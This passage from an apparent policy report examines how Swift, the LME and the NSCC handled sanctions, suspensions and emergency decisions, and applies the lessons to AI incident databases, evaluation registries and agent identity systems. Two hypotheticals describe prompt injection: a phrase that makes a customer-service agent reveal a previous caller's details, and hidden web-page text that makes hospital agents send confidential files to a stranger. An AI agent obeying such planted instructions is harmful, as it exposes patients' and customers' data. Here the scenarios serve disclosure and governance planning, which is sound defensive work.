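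Two years later, Swift faced calls to disconnect Russia over Ukraine, and Israel over its treatment of the Palestinians. Britain had reportedly proposed cutting off Russia before an EU summit, and pro-Palestinian groups were lobbying to cut off Israel, according to PYMNTS's *SWIFT Says It "Has No Authority" To Unplug Russia Or Israel*. The EU had not ordered either disconnection. Swift (2014) replied that it "will not make unilateral decisions to disconnect institutions from its network" in response to political pressure. It said it had no authority to make sanctions decisions, which belonged to governments and legislators.

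Swift followed the same rule when sanctions ended. In January 2016, under the nuclear deal with Iran, the EU removed many Iranian banks from its list, and Swift reconnected them.

### The November 2018 suspension

In 2017, Swift went further than the law required. Belgium had withdrawn its authorisations for dealings with North Korean banks, according to Baker McKenzie's *SWIFT bars access to its platform for North Korean banks*. Reports at the time described the withdrawal as covering the banks under UN sanctions. Swift then cut off the remaining North Korean banks, saying they no longer met its membership criteria. FDD notes that these banks weren't under EU sanctions, and quotes a European Commission spokesperson who called the decision "a commercial matter for SWIFT".

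The next case was much more contentious because Europe and the United States disagreed. On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Iran deal. The Treasury warned that it would sanction messaging services unless they disconnected Iran's central bank and other listed banks by 4 November, according to FDD. The EU still supported the deal and updated its blocking statute, which prohibits European companies from complying with certain foreign sanctions, to cover the reinstated US sanctions. Swift therefore risked American penalties if it kept the banks and European penalties if it cut them off to comply with US law, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SWIFT Suspends Iran Banks*.

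In October the US government seemed to be relenting. Al-Monitor (2018) relayed a report that Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin had told foreign governments he was backing off, although harder-line officials wanted to threaten Swift's directors with sanctions. *Trump officials signal acceptance of Iran remaining in SWIFT* (bne IntelliNews, 2018) reported speculation that Mnuchin thought keeping Iran connected would produce intelligence.

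US sanctions returned on 5 November, and Swift announced the same day that it was suspending certain Iranian banks. In a statement quoted in Inquirer's *US sanctions* (2018), Swift called the step "regrettable" and presented it as part of its mission as a neutral provider. It said it was protecting "the stability and integrity of the wider global financial system" and did not mention the US sanctions. Three days later, Mnuchin praised Swift for making "the right decision to protect the integrity of the international financial system", according to the Sovereign Wealth Fund Institute's *Mnuchin* (2018). On 9 November, Swift's chief executive said the disconnections would happen over the weekend, according to Gulf News' *SWIFT says decision ‘in the interest of stability’*.

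Swift now calls this an "isolated event" and says it acted on "an assessment of the economic situation". It says it may need to restrict access in exceptional circumstances, when the wider financial system is at risk. It does not give the assessment's findings, but if the United States had sanctioned Swift or the banks on its board, other banks might have hesitated to use the network, and ordinary payments in many countries could have failed.

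Euromoney's *Banking* reported that most observers saw Swift as falling in line with Washington. DW's *SWIFT slows Trump's Iran sanctions* (2018) described Swift as claiming neutrality even though it had yielded to American influence before.

Both accounts can be true, because the danger to the financial system came largely from the American threat. Stability is therefore a poor limit on Swift's power, because any government strong enough to endanger the network can threaten it and so give Swift a reason to obey.

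The suspension is also hard to reconcile with Swift's statement that it has no authority to make sanctions decisions, because no EU law required the suspension. Mnuchin understood that the cut-off covered Iran's central bank and the institutions "designated" by the United States. If Swift had chosen the banks on grounds of financial stability alone, its choice would be unlikely to match an American sanctions list. On its website, Swift lists 2012, 2022 and 2025 as the years in which it disconnected banks for sanctions purposes, but leaves out 2018.

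The stated reason also doesn't fit the usual description of Swift's powers. The Banque de France, one of Swift's overseers, writes in *SWIFT, a key player at the heart of financial transactions* (2022) that Swift can suspend services only for maintenance, for IT security or resilience, to comply with the law or a legal decision, or because a client has broken its contract. Protecting the wider economy isn't one of these reasons, unless "resilience" includes protecting Swift from American sanctions.

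Swift could have acted more openly by asking the European Commission for permission to follow US sanctions, which a company can do if refusing would seriously damage its own interests or the EU's. Clearstream, a German securities depository, obtained such permission for its dealings with Iran. An Iranian bank whose securities Clearstream held challenged the decision, and an EU court dismissed the case in December 2025, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *General Court of the EU Issues Blocking Statute Decision* (2025). The bank lost, but it had a formal decision to challenge, while the banks that Swift suspended had only a short statement about stability.

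Since the suspension, the EU has again barred messaging services for listed entities, as Steptoe's *The EU reimposes nuclear-related sanctions on Iran* explains. The ban is part of the nuclear sanctions on Iran that the EU restored in September 2025 through the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1975 of 29 September 2025* (2025), which amended the 2012 regulation.

### Russia and Belarus since 2022

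After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU ordered Swift to exclude Russian banks, which Swift had refused to do on its own in 2014. Swift disconnected seven Russian banks on 12 March 2022 and three Belarusian banks on 20 March. The EU imposed the bans by amending Regulation 833/2014 for Russia and Regulation 765/2006 for Belarus. The EU did not extend the ban to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, until June, partly because European countries were still paying for Russian energy.

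The early orders left a gap because a disconnected bank that wasn't also under an asset freeze could still lawfully make payments by paper, fax or email, as the European Commission's *Specialised financial messaging services* (2023) confirmed. A Belgian company could therefore accept money from a customer of a disconnected Russian bank for a permitted export, if both sides' banks were willing to process the payment manually.

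Further disconnections followed in March and July 2025. The July regulation turned the existing messaging restriction into a transaction ban, which prohibits EU companies from doing almost any business with the listed banks, so they could no longer lawfully get around the restriction by using fax. By April 2026 the EU had excluded 70 Russian banks from its market, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia* (2026). The total passed 100 in July 2026, according to the Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026).

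On 23 November 2026 the European Commission proposed removing 60 banks from Swift. All 27 member states have to endorse the plan and may change it (Cook, 2026, *EU proposes sweeping new Russia sanctions targeting banks, crypto and sports events*). EU sanctions now reach nearly all of Russia's major banks, according to the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, *The EU extends sanctions to nearly all major Russian banks*).

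These orders have a much clearer legal basis than the 2018 suspension. The EU also uses them much more often than Swift implied in 2012, when it described the measure as exceptional, and Swift has no say over how often that happens.

### Weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman developed the best-known theory of this kind of pressure in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that new members of global networks tend to connect to the hubs that most others already use, so a few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic. Firms build these hubs for efficiency, but governments can later use them for coercion.

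Farrell and Newman describe two ways a government can use a hub such as Swift. With the "panopticon effect", it gathers information that passes through the hub, as the US Treasury did after 2001. With the "chokepoint effect", it cuts opponents off from the hub, as the EU did to Iranian and Russian banks. A government needs legal power over the hub and domestic institutions that can use it, such as an agency able to demand records or compile a list of banks. Few governments have both, so the networks give the United States and the EU an advantage that smaller countries can't easily copy.

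The theory explains 2001 well, because a full copy of the data was stored in Virginia. It fits 2018 less easily. Swift had its headquarters in Belgium and European law prohibited it from complying, yet the American threat seems to have worked, probably because banks needed dollars and access to the US market. Farrell and Newman could reply that the dollar system is itself a hub, but then moving a utility to another country gives it little protection if its members still depend on the dollar.

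Critics can also point out that hubs have some freedom. Swift refused the calls made in 2014, and the US Treasury had to negotiate with Europe because of Swift's Swiss data centre. A government with legal power over a hub may still need allies to exercise that power, as the United States did in 2012.

Cutting off a country's banks also doesn't guarantee that the country will change its policy. Russia was still fighting in Ukraine almost five years after the invasion. Governments should therefore be cautious about what they expect from such pressure, but this doesn't refute Farrell and Newman's theory of how they apply it. Farrell and Newman expected targets to look for ways around the hubs, so the growth of alternative networks is a useful test of how long the advantage will last.

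### What disconnection did to payments

Swift disconnects a bank by removing its identifier code from the network's register, so the bank can't send or receive messages. The Banque de France explains that a disconnected bank can try manual methods, but these are slower, and every bank involved in a payment has to use the same one. If the disconnected bank sends payments through a partner that is still connected, the partner may be breaking sanctions too.

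Suspension from Swift particularly hurts trade finance. Exporters often rely on a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay once it receives documents proving shipment. Banks normally exchange these letters over Swift. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) expected the 2018 suspension to affect trade finance with Iran.

The effect of disconnection on trade is harder to measure. Maria Shagina, a sanctions researcher, wrote for the Carnegie Moscow Center in 2021 that Iran had lost almost half its oil export revenue and 30% of its foreign trade after the 2012 cut-off. But the EU stopped buying Iranian oil that year, and the United States was penalising banks that handled payments for it, so the loss of Swift was only one of several causes.

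Russia's experience shows how uncertain such forecasts are. In 2014 Alexei Kudrin, a former finance minister, predicted that losing Swift could shrink the Russian economy by 5% in a year. After the partial cut-off of 2022 the economy shrank by much less and then grew again, helped by high energy prices and the banks that the EU had left connected to Swift. The Commission reports that EU exports to Russia in 2025 were 66% below their 2021 level and imports 83% below. Most of that fall was probably caused by bans on the goods themselves rather than by the Swift cut-off, and the Commission has an interest in presenting its sanctions as effective.

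Banks excluded from Swift also find other ways to move money. *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking networks* (Shalal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Treasury's financial crimes unit identified nearly $15 billion of activity between January 2025 and August 2026 that was potentially linked to Iranian shadow banking, or about $750 million a month. This doesn't show that exclusion failed, since it makes payments more expensive and probably prevents some. But the authorities now have to search for payments they might once have seen in Swift messages, which is why some American officials reportedly preferred to keep Iran connected.

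### The Russian and Chinese alternatives

Russia began building its own messaging network, the SPFS, after the threats of 2014. By early 2024 it had 557 members, including 159 foreign members from 20 countries. Swift has more than 11,500 users. Foreign banks also risk sanctions by joining the SPFS. In April 2026 the EU extended its transaction ban to four banks in Kyrgyzstan, Laos and Azerbaijan for helping Russia evade sanctions or connecting to the SPFS. In July it added another Kyrgyz bank connected to the network, according to EEAS's *21st package of sanctions*. The small number of foreign members therefore reflects fear of punishment as well as weak demand.

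China's CIPS, which opened in 2015, is a bigger challenger but does a different job. It settles payments in yuan and can also carry messages. In 2024 it handled about 175 trillion yuan (roughly $24 trillion), up 43% from 2023. That is about $100 billion per working day, around a twentieth of what the dollar system CHIPS handled in 2025. CIPS made about 8 million payments in all of 2024, while Swift carries over 53 million messages a day. Payments and messages aren't equivalent, but the gap is large enough for the comparison to be informative.

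Many banks that reach CIPS indirectly still use Swift to send their payment instructions, so some of CIPS's growth adds to Swift's traffic. Chinese companies would also have used the yuan more as their trade grew, even without sanctions. So far, the alternatives look like a backup for countries that expect to lose access to Swift, and they cost more and reach fewer banks. Each new round of exclusions may make them more attractive.

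### What governments could demand from AI utilities

An AI utility could face the same two demands, for information and for exclusion.

| System | What a host government could demand | How it could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident database | Raw reports, with agents' logs, users' data and working attack methods | To investigate users, or to exploit a flaw in foreign companies' systems before anyone fixes it |
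| Evaluation registry | Unpublished scores and secret test questions | To learn what a foreign model can do, or to delay bad news about a domestic one |
| Identity system | Records of agents' activities, or the revocation of foreign models' credentials | To watch foreign companies' dealings, or to shut them out of trade |

Suppose a Korean developer discovers that a short phrase makes its AI customer service agent reveal the previous caller's details. The developer sends the phrase and the logs to an incident database in the United States. Other developers receive a warning without the phrase, but an American intelligence agency obtains the full report under a secret order. The agency could use the flaw for weeks before the developer's customers install the fix. If the developer found out, it might stop reporting incidents, and other foreign developers probably would too.

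An evaluation registry would hold fewer personal details than Swift, but its unpublished results may be just as sensitive. The host government could learn which foreign models are good at finding software flaws months before their release. It could also press the registry to withhold a poor safety score for a domestic company that was about to win a defence contract. Readers would see an empty entry and might assume the test was delayed.

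Suppose the bakery in Leeds buys flour through an agent built on a Chinese open-weight model, and the United States orders an identity register to cancel the credentials of every agent that uses Chinese models. British law allows the model, and the bakery has done nothing wrong, but every mill that relies on the register would turn the bakery's agent away. A government might not need a formal order, because it could threaten the register's directors or their employers, as some American officials wanted to do with Swift in 2018.

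### Choosing a legal home

The country where a utility is based determines which orders it must obey, so founders should choose that country before they collect any records. Because Swift was based in Belgium, it could answer most demands simply by saying that it followed EU law. That answer stopped calls from campaigners and individual governments in 2014, but it didn't stop a more powerful country from making its own threats.

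The registered address also matters less than where the staff, servers, funders and main users are. The three developers planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI are American. If they registered it in Geneva but kept its engineers in San Francisco, a US court could still order those engineers to hand over what they could access. Operating without government oversight, as planned, wouldn't exempt it from subpoenas either. Renting servers in Frankfurt from an American cloud company would help only partly, because US authorities can sometimes demand data that such companies store abroad.

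A small neutral country has fewer rivals to spy on but less power to resist a large country. Its neutrality can also change. Switzerland, which hosts many international bodies, adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia in 2022.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest protection is to hold less data. The economist Dirk Niepelt considered the EU's countermeasures, including the blocking statute, ineffective. He argued in 2018 that ignorance is a state's best defence against foreign pressure to monitor others, because a government can't hand over what it doesn't know. The same applies to an incident database. If it receives 200 raw reports a month and deletes the logs after three months, a subpoena can force its operator to hand over at most 600 sets of logs, compared with 12,000 if it keeps them for five years.

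Deleting logs makes it harder to reopen an old case or to check whether a developer has repeated a failure. The database could reduce this problem by keeping a written summary and a digital fingerprint of each log, while the developer stores the original for five years. An investigator could then ask the developer for the log and use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it.

Storing less information can also limit exclusion. A utility whose register records only who operates each agent can't easily obey an order to cancel every agent that runs a Chinese model, because the register doesn't show which ones do. But the register, like GLEIF's proposed credential for agents, also doesn't show whom to warn about a dangerous flaw in that model. Founders have to decide which of these risks is worse. As a compromise, a separate service with no power over credentials could let operators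 sign up for safety warnings about the models they use.

The utility could publish a legal threshold for obeying a government. It might act only on a written order that is binding in its home country, names the company concerned and cites a law. It would refuse informal requests and publish how many it received. Under such a rule, Swift would have had to ask the Commission for permission in 2018 or admit that it was breaking its own policy. The rule is easy to follow until a powerful government threatens to ruin the utility, when the directors may break it. It also doesn't protect against bad laws, since the home government can write an order that meets every condition.

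Notice and appeal would give the affected company the order, the reasons and a chance to challenge them. Courts sometimes find that governments have made mistakes. In January 2013 an EU court annulled the sanctions on the Iranian bank Mellat because the evidence against it was inadequate. But the Council of the EU appealed, and the EU's highest court didn't dismiss the appeal until February 2016, about a month after the EU had lifted sanctions on many Iranian banks under the nuclear deal. An AI developer that lost its credentials for three years probably wouldn't survive, so appeals need to be decided within weeks.

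Giving notice can also defeat a legitimate investigation by warning the suspect. An independent reviewer with security clearance could examine secret orders on the suspect's behalf, much as the overseers of the EU-US agreement can block a search. The utility would then tell the company about the order after a fixed period, unless a judge extended it. The host government would have to accept the reviewer.

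Hosting in several jurisdictions can make data harder or easier for governments to obtain, depending on what each site holds. Swift's two data centres made the service more reliable, but the full copy in Virginia gave the Treasury access to European payments. Suppose each host government has a 10% chance in a given year of demanding all the raw reports, independently of the others. The chance of losing them is 10% with one site and 27% with full copies in three countries. If the operator instead encrypts the reports so that two of the three sites must cooperate to read them, the chance falls to about 3%.

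The last figure is too optimistic for three close allies, which might make the demand together. The encryption also adds cost and delay, and investigators couldn't read anything if two sites failed. An identity system with several hosts could use a different safeguard, in which each country's order cancels a credential only within that country. An American ban would then stop the bakery's agent from buying in Chicago but not in York. However, a dangerous operator could keep trading wherever a government chose to protect it.

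Treaty immunity offers the strongest legal protection. The Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland, which serves central banks, has agreements that shield its archives and much of its property from national authorities. But governments negotiate such treaties slowly, and they would probably want seats on the board in return. Immunity could also prevent a patient from suing over a false record, unless the treaty required the utility to accept independent arbitration. Immunity doesn't guarantee neutrality either. The Bank for International Settlements suspended Russia's central bank from its services in March 2022, although no national court could have forced it to.

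An incident database would benefit most from short retention and split encryption, which its founders can set up without anyone's permission. For an identity system, the published threshold and a fast appeal matter more, because the main danger is exclusion. Treaty immunity might be worth seeking later, if several governments come to depend on the same utility.

### When exclusion is justified

None of these remedies should make exclusion impossible. A payment network that served everyone unconditionally would help an invading army buy weapons, and an elected government can reasonably forbid companies on its territory from providing that help. A utility that refused every such order would put its own judgement above the law without being accountable to voters.

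An AI register could face an equally strong case for exclusion. If a court had good evidence that a company's agents were extorting money from hospitals, the issuer should cancel their credentials, even if the company's home government objected. The same applies to a laboratory that sold access to a model for designing chemical weapons. An order to exclude every developer from a rival country would be much harder to defend, because it would punish companies for their nationality rather than their conduct.

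The order should also cover only what creates the danger, so that a laboratory barred from downloading attack methods could still report its own failures.

Even FDD, which wanted Iran's banks cut off from Swift, warned American policymakers to hesitate before using the same threat in fast-changing crises. Each exclusion gives other countries a reason to build a separate system, which in finance makes payments slower and more expensive. With AI incidents, American and Chinese developers could each end up keeping a database the other can't read, and one side could repeat a failure the other had already recorded.

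## Emergency decisions and the power to suspend

An operator can also shut firms out on its own authority, as Swift did to Iranian banks in 2018. In a crisis it may have only hours to decide, and some members will gain from whatever it does. The US stock clearing house faced such a decision in January 2021, and the London Metal Exchange (LME) did in March 2022. Both cases raise three separate questions: whether the operator had the power to act, whether its process was fair, and whether the people deciding had conflicts of interest.

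### The nickel price doubles overnight

The LME runs a market in industrial metals, and its sister company, LME Clear, guarantees the trades. In early March 2022, nickel for delivery in three months cost about $29,000 a tonne. Several companies, including the Chinese nickel user Tsingshan, held large short positions, which lose money when the price rises. Home (2023) reports that four big short holders and one financial firm on the other side were central to what followed.

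On Monday 7 March, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the nickel price rose by two thirds to close at $48,078. Holders of short positions had to deposit more margin or buy nickel to close them, and their buying pushed the price up further in a short squeeze. The price peaked at $101,365 at 6.08 the next morning, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Elliott Associates) v London Metal Exchange* (2024).

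The LME used "price bands" that rejected orders too far from recent prices. *Final Notice* (2025), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes how the exchange left a junior team in Hong Kong to watch the market overnight. The team thought its job was to let genuine trades through, and at 4.49am London time, with the price at $60,000, it switched the bands off. They had been limiting price moves to $6,000 an hour. Without them, the price rose $41,365 in 79 minutes. The team emailed London, but nobody there was reading the emails.

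The LME's chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, woke at about 5.30 and saw the price. At 7.24 LME Clear circulated an estimate that members would owe another $19.75 billion in margin by 9am. A member that was short 1,000 tonnes would have needed about $32 million more than at Monday's close. LME Clear had already demanded a record $7.05 billion on Monday, and three members had paid late. It now expected at least five members to default. The LME suspended nickel trading at 8.15.

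### Cancelling the trades

That left the question of what to do about the trades that firms had already made that morning. At 9am, Chamberlain met remotely for 52 minutes with Adrian Farnham, LME Clear's chief executive, and at least 23 other executives.

| Option | Extra margin due | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the trades and base margin on their prices | $19.75 billion | Several members would probably default |
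| Keep the trades and base margin on Monday's closing price | $570 million | LME Clear might have to honour trades at up to $100,000 with collateral based on $48,078 |
| Keep the trades but change their prices | Not calculated | It would force firms into deals they hadn't agreed to |
| Cancel the trades | None from these trades | Sellers would lose their profits |

At 12.05pm the LME cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, because nobody at the meeting could say when the market had become disorderly. The FCA values those trades at $13.4 billion, while Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal rejects $12 billion challenge to London Metal Exchange* (2024) uses a lower figure. Firms that had bought near the peak were released from their purchases, and short holders avoided enormous margin calls. The hedge fund Elliott lost about $456 million in profits and the trading firm Jane Street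 about $15 million, according to The Independent's *US hedge fund loses £360m legal challenge against London Metal Exchange*.

Farnham's defence was that defaults could have started a "death spiral". LME Clear would have taken over each failed member's short position and bought nickel to close it, raising the price and causing the next default. This is a strong argument for halting trading but a weaker one for cancelling trades four hours later, because LME Clear couldn't buy nickel while the market was shut, as the Court of Appeal acknowledged. The court, however, saw other dangers in waiting, because LME Clear might not hold enough collateral until someone decided whether the trades stood, and members close to default could keep taking risks in other metals.

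### Power, fairness and conflict at the LME

Elliott and Jane Street sued the London Metal Exchange for cancelling nickel trades. The High Court ruled for the exchange on 29 November 2023 (Stephenson Harwood, *London Metal Exchange wins High Court ruling over cancelled nickel trades*), and the Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024.

The LME clearly had the power to cancel trades. Its rulebook let it do so where it considered this "appropriate", and legislation limited that to exceptional cases. Elliott argued that an EU technical standard allowed cancellation only after a malfunction and under a published policy. The court replied that the standard covered algorithmic trading, which Elliott had not used.

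Fairness was a closer question. The High Court had given the LME wide discretion over whom to consult, but the Court of Appeal held that judges must decide for themselves whether a procedure was fair. It still found this one fair, because the 8.15 notice had warned that the LME might reverse trades, leaving almost four hours to object, and Elliott couldn't identify anything it would have said that could have changed the result.

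However, the notice invited questions only from members, and Elliott wasn't one. Members had been contacting the exchange since before 6am about margin they couldn't pay, and one had told it to cancel the trades. The LME therefore heard from firms that would gain from cancellation and made no effort to hear from the sellers. Jane Street said that exchanges should cancel trades made in good faith only after "rigorous analysis and utmost consideration" (Tobin and Desai, 2023, *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*).

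The court also found that the LME had acted for the market as a whole, and Elliott didn't allege bad faith. That settles whether the LME misused its power, but leaves open whether someone more independent should have held it. LME Clear could have lost its own money in a default, and the same Hong Kong company owns both LME Clear and the exchange. Each chief executive made his own decision, but once Farnham had refused to base margin on Monday's price, Chamberlain had little choice. UK law also shields exchanges from most claims for damages over regulatory decisions, so Elliott could seek compensation only by showing a breach of its human rights.

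In March 2025 the FCA fined the LME £9.2 million, after a 30% discount for settling. The fine was for weak controls, not for cancelling the trades, and was about a fortieth of Elliott's loss. The FCA called it its first enforcement action against a UK exchange. Senior managers hadn't known that the price bands were suspended when they cancelled the trades. They found out around the next day, but the LME didn't tell the FCA until 19 May.

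### The demand on Robinhood

In January 2021 small investors, encouraged by social media, rushed to buy shares in GameStop, a video game retailer. Many used the broker Robinhood, which had to deposit margin with the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC), DTCC's clearing house for shares. Robinhood's requirement rose from $125 million on 25 January to $1.4 billion on the morning of 28 January, according to IR Magazine. The NSCC also calculated an "excess capital premium charge" of more than $2.2 billion.

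This charge applied when a member's margin requirement was larger than its capital. The SEC (2023) gives the formula, which in slightly simplified form is:

charge = (margin requirement − capital) × (margin requirement ÷ capital)

Suppose a broker has $100 million of capital. If its margin requirement is $150 million, the charge is $50 million × 1.5, or $75 million. If the requirement doubles to $300 million, the charge is $200 million × 3, or $600 million. Doubling the requirement therefore makes the charge eight times as large, on top of the extra margin, when the broker can least afford it.

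Robinhood told DTCC before the market opened that it couldn't pay. It stopped customers from buying GameStop and some other popular shares, though they could still sell them. The value of the GameStop shares its customers held fell from a peak of $2.6 billion before the restrictions to $1.2 billion the next day. Robinhood also raised $1 billion from investors by the 10am deadline, according to Quartz.

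The NSCC then waived the premium charge for all six firms that owed it that morning, a total of $9.7 billion. Staff of the US House Financial Services Committee concluded in 2022 that Robinhood would have defaulted without the waiver. NSCC officials gave the committee much the same defence as the LME's, that several firms might have failed at once and the clearing house would have had to sell off their positions in a volatile market.

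NSCC rules allowed the waiver, but the process was less satisfactory. Timothy Cuddihy, DTCC's head of financial risk, could have granted the waiver alone, though he consulted senior colleagues and a risk committee. He had no detailed written policy to follow, and he learned from Bloomberg that Robinhood had restricted trading. Robinhood heard that the NSCC was reviewing the firm's charge but not why, and its executives told the committee that they never got a detailed explanation.

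The committee's report contains no evidence that Cuddihy had a personal conflict, and he treated all six firms alike. But members share the losses from a default, so the waiver exposed the other members to more risk. Some firms also benefited from such waivers repeatedly. From January 2019 to mid-February 2021, the NSCC calculated $67 billion in charges for one broker, Instinet, but applied only about a quarter of that. Firms that expect a waiver have less reason to hold enough capital. One Robinhood executive remarked that the firm was too big for the NSCC "to actually shut us down".

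### Written rules and room for judgement

| Design choice | Experience in the two cases |
|---|---|
| Triggers written in advance | On Monday evening an LME committee discussed halting trading after a 10% rise, but set no limit. That limit would have stopped trading by 2.54am, before Elliott's first trade at 4.23 |
| A named decision-maker | Only senior managers in London could halt trading, and none was on duty overnight |
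| Recusal | Executives of a clearing house that could lose money in a default helped decide the sellers' fate |
| A time limit | The LME first closed the market for "at minimum, the remainder of today", and it stayed shut for eight days. The NSCC's waiver had an end date, 1 February |
| Immediate notice | Elliott learned of the LME's suspension within minutes, but Robinhood didn't know why its charge was under review |
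| Published reasons | The LME published brief notices. The NSCC gave Robinhood no detailed explanation |
| Review afterwards | The LME hired its own reviewer, the consultancy Oliver Wyman, whose report gave no opinion on whether the suspension was right, according to Katten |

Fixed rules can fail too. The LME thought Monday's rise was orderly because traders reasonably feared that sanctions would cut off Russian nickel. A 10% limit would have halted trading that day as well, leaving firms with good reasons to buy unable to do so. Traders may also rush to deal before the price reaches a known limit, or trade elsewhere. Shanghai's nickel market had halted after a 15% rise that Tuesday, while London's stayed open. The LME now limits daily price moves, but it had to set the limits wide enough to allow for price changes caused by real news.

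The NSCC tried to go further in May 2022, when it proposed giving up its discretion to waive or reduce the premium charge. Robinhood and another broker, Apex, objected that the NSCC hadn't explained what would happen to members that incurred the charge. In November the NSCC put the waiver back for "exigent circumstances", such as extreme market conditions, and the SEC approved the new rules in February 2023. They specify how senior an officer must be to grant a waiver, and require a written report that the affected member can request.

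The rules also cap the formula's multiplier at two. The broker with $100 million of capital and a $300 million requirement would now pay $400 million instead of $600 million, if the other inputs stayed the same. The NSCC estimated that its changes would have cut the charges it calculated between June 2020 and the end of 2021 from $51.3 billion to $17.4 billion, without weakening its protection against defaults. By making the rule less extreme, the changes removed much of the need for exceptions.

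The written rules sensibly specify who takes charge and what they must record, and leave a person to decide what to do. But the NSCC still judges "in its sole discretion" whether conditions are extreme, and the rules don't guarantee that the other members, who bear the added risk, will see the report.

### A flaw in several developers' models

Suppose a researcher tells the operator of an AI incident database and evaluation registry that a short passage hidden in a web page makes agents built on models from Developers A, B and E send confidential files to a stranger. Hospitals use these agents to handle patients' records. E's model is open-weight, so many people run their own copies. The registry lists all three models as having passed a test for resisting hidden instructions.

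The operator should first warn the people who can fix the flaw, then those who can limit the harm by switching something off, then developers that need to check their own unreleased models. It should quickly tell the public that a problem exists, but not how to exploit it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the operator should warn the hospitals at the same time as the developers.

A named duty officer on the operator's staff should make these decisions, with a deputy on call at night. None of the developers should make them, because A, B and E want to protect their reputations, and C and D would gain if their rivals lost their listings. Experts who used to work for a developer could answer technical questions but not decide.

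| Time | What the operator does | How a member could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9am | Logs the report and restricts it to named staff | An employee on loan from A could tip off A |
| 11am | Reproduces the flaw, tests C's and D's public models, and declares an emergency if the flaw meets the written trigger | A could dispute the test to delay the declaration |
| Noon | Sends A, B and E the details at the same moment, along with the regulator's investigators | With a head start, A could fix its model and advertise it as the safe choice |
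| 1pm | Tells hospitals which functions to switch off, and publishes a numbered placeholder without the developers' names | Staff who already know could sell shares in A before the news spreads |
| 3pm | Sends C and D warning signs to look for in unreleased models, but not the attack itself | D's sales team could use the warning to win over A's customers |
| 6pm | Closes written comments from the developers, the hospitals and the researcher | A could ask for a delay until after Wednesday's product launch |
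| 9pm | Decides on all three listings by the same test, and sends each developer its reasons | B, having fixed its model, could press for A's immediate suspension |
| Thursday, 11am | Ends its emergency powers, unless the public directors extend them for a stated period | A developer without a fix could seek an extension to keep the entry hidden |
| Within 30 days | Publishes a review by an outsider whom the public directors chose | Members could press for a narrow review that avoids their own conduct |

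The trigger at 11am might require a flaw that works on at least two developers' models and could cause serious harm. The duty officer should also be able to declare an emergency when a flaw falls just outside that definition, but would have to give written reasons. Everyone who receives a warning should agree in advance not to trade on it or use it in sales, and the operator should log who opens it and when.

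Suspending a listing differs from revoking a misbehaving agent's credential, because these developers may have broken no rule. A public suspension would also tell attackers which models to try. If A and B can block the attack by Monday evening, the operator should leave their listings up and add a dated note once the fix is in place. It should suspend a listing if the developer has no fix by Thursday, or sooner if attackers are already using the flaw. In the meantime, it can privately warn hospitals that are about to buy one of the models.

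E's model needs different treatment because E can only publish a new version and hope that people install it, whereas A and B can update every copy on their own servers. Keeping the full entry secret for the usual 90 days would leave many of E's users unprotected without their knowing it, so the operator should publish a way to filter out the hidden instructions once A and B have fixed their models, even though this gives attackers some clues. E might ask for more time because its model would look the worst, while A and B would have a commercial reason to want the news out. The duty officer should set the publication date by weighing how many users can protect themselves with the information against how much it would help an attacker.

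A rule that suspended any listing within 12 hours of a serious report about it would be simpler, but D could abuse it by filing a plausible false report about A the day before a hospital chose between them. If the flaw affected all five developers, the same rule would leave hospitals with no listed model, and some might have to stop using tools that their patients depend on.

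## Public oversight of the utility

An operator can publish good emergency rules and then ignore them. Some of its members may gain when it does, so public authorities usually oversee financial utilities too. Swift, the network that carries payment messages, is a useful case for AI because its overseers relied on persuasion for more than 25 years before a law gave them formal powers.

### Who oversees Swift

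Nikolaï Boeckx, who heads Swift oversight at the National Bank of Belgium, writes in Financial Forum that Swift is "neither a bank nor a financial market infrastructure". The rules for banks and payment systems therefore didn't apply to it directly. But so many payment systems depended on Swift that the central banks of the G10, a group of eleven industrialised countries, formalised cooperative oversight of it in 1997, an arrangement in which several authorities supervise one cross-border utility and one of them leads.

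The National Bank of Belgium leads because Swift has its headquarters near Brussels. It signed a memorandum of understanding with Swift, and separate ones with the other ten G10 central banks and the European Central Bank. Four groups divide the work:

| Group | What it does |
|---|---|
| Technical Group | Examines Swift's operations and security, and reports to the Oversight Group |
| Oversight Group | Sets strategy and decides what to recommend |
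| Executive Group | Presents the recommendations to Swift's board and senior managers |
| Oversight Forum | Lets a wider set of central banks discuss conclusions and priorities |

An undated list on Swift's website shows 15 central banks that belong only to the Forum: those of Argentina, Australia, Brazil, China, Hong Kong, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Spain and Turkey. These banks can question Swift's managers and comment on the overseers' plans, but the Oversight Group makes the decisions.

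A smaller group can agree more easily. If each central bank had a 5% chance of objecting to a recommendation, independently of the others, at least one of the 12 decision-makers would object 46% of the time. If all 27 central banks made the decisions, the figure would be 75%. But the G10 dates from 1962, and banks in China and India now depend on Swift too.

The overseers judge Swift against five "high-level expectations", which Annex F of the PFMI extends to other critical service providers:

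1. Risk identification and management: Swift should find the risks to its service and control them.
2. Information security: it should keep messages confidential and unaltered.
3. Reliability and resilience: the service should stay available and recover quickly from a failure.
4. Technology planning: Swift should plan for changes in its technology over the system's whole life.
5. Communication with users: customers should learn enough to manage their own risks from using Swift.

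The overseers read Swift's board papers, security audits and incident reports, and sometimes visit. In 2023, central bank staff spent a week reviewing how Swift manages its suppliers. Swift also helps the overseers identify which of its internal documents might be relevant, so they may never learn of a document that Swift doesn't mention.

If Swift rejected a recommendation, the overseers' main tool was "moral suasion". This had some force because some of the same central banks supervise the commercial banks that own Swift. But the National Bank of Belgium couldn't fine Swift for failing to meet an expectation.

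### The Bangladesh Bank theft

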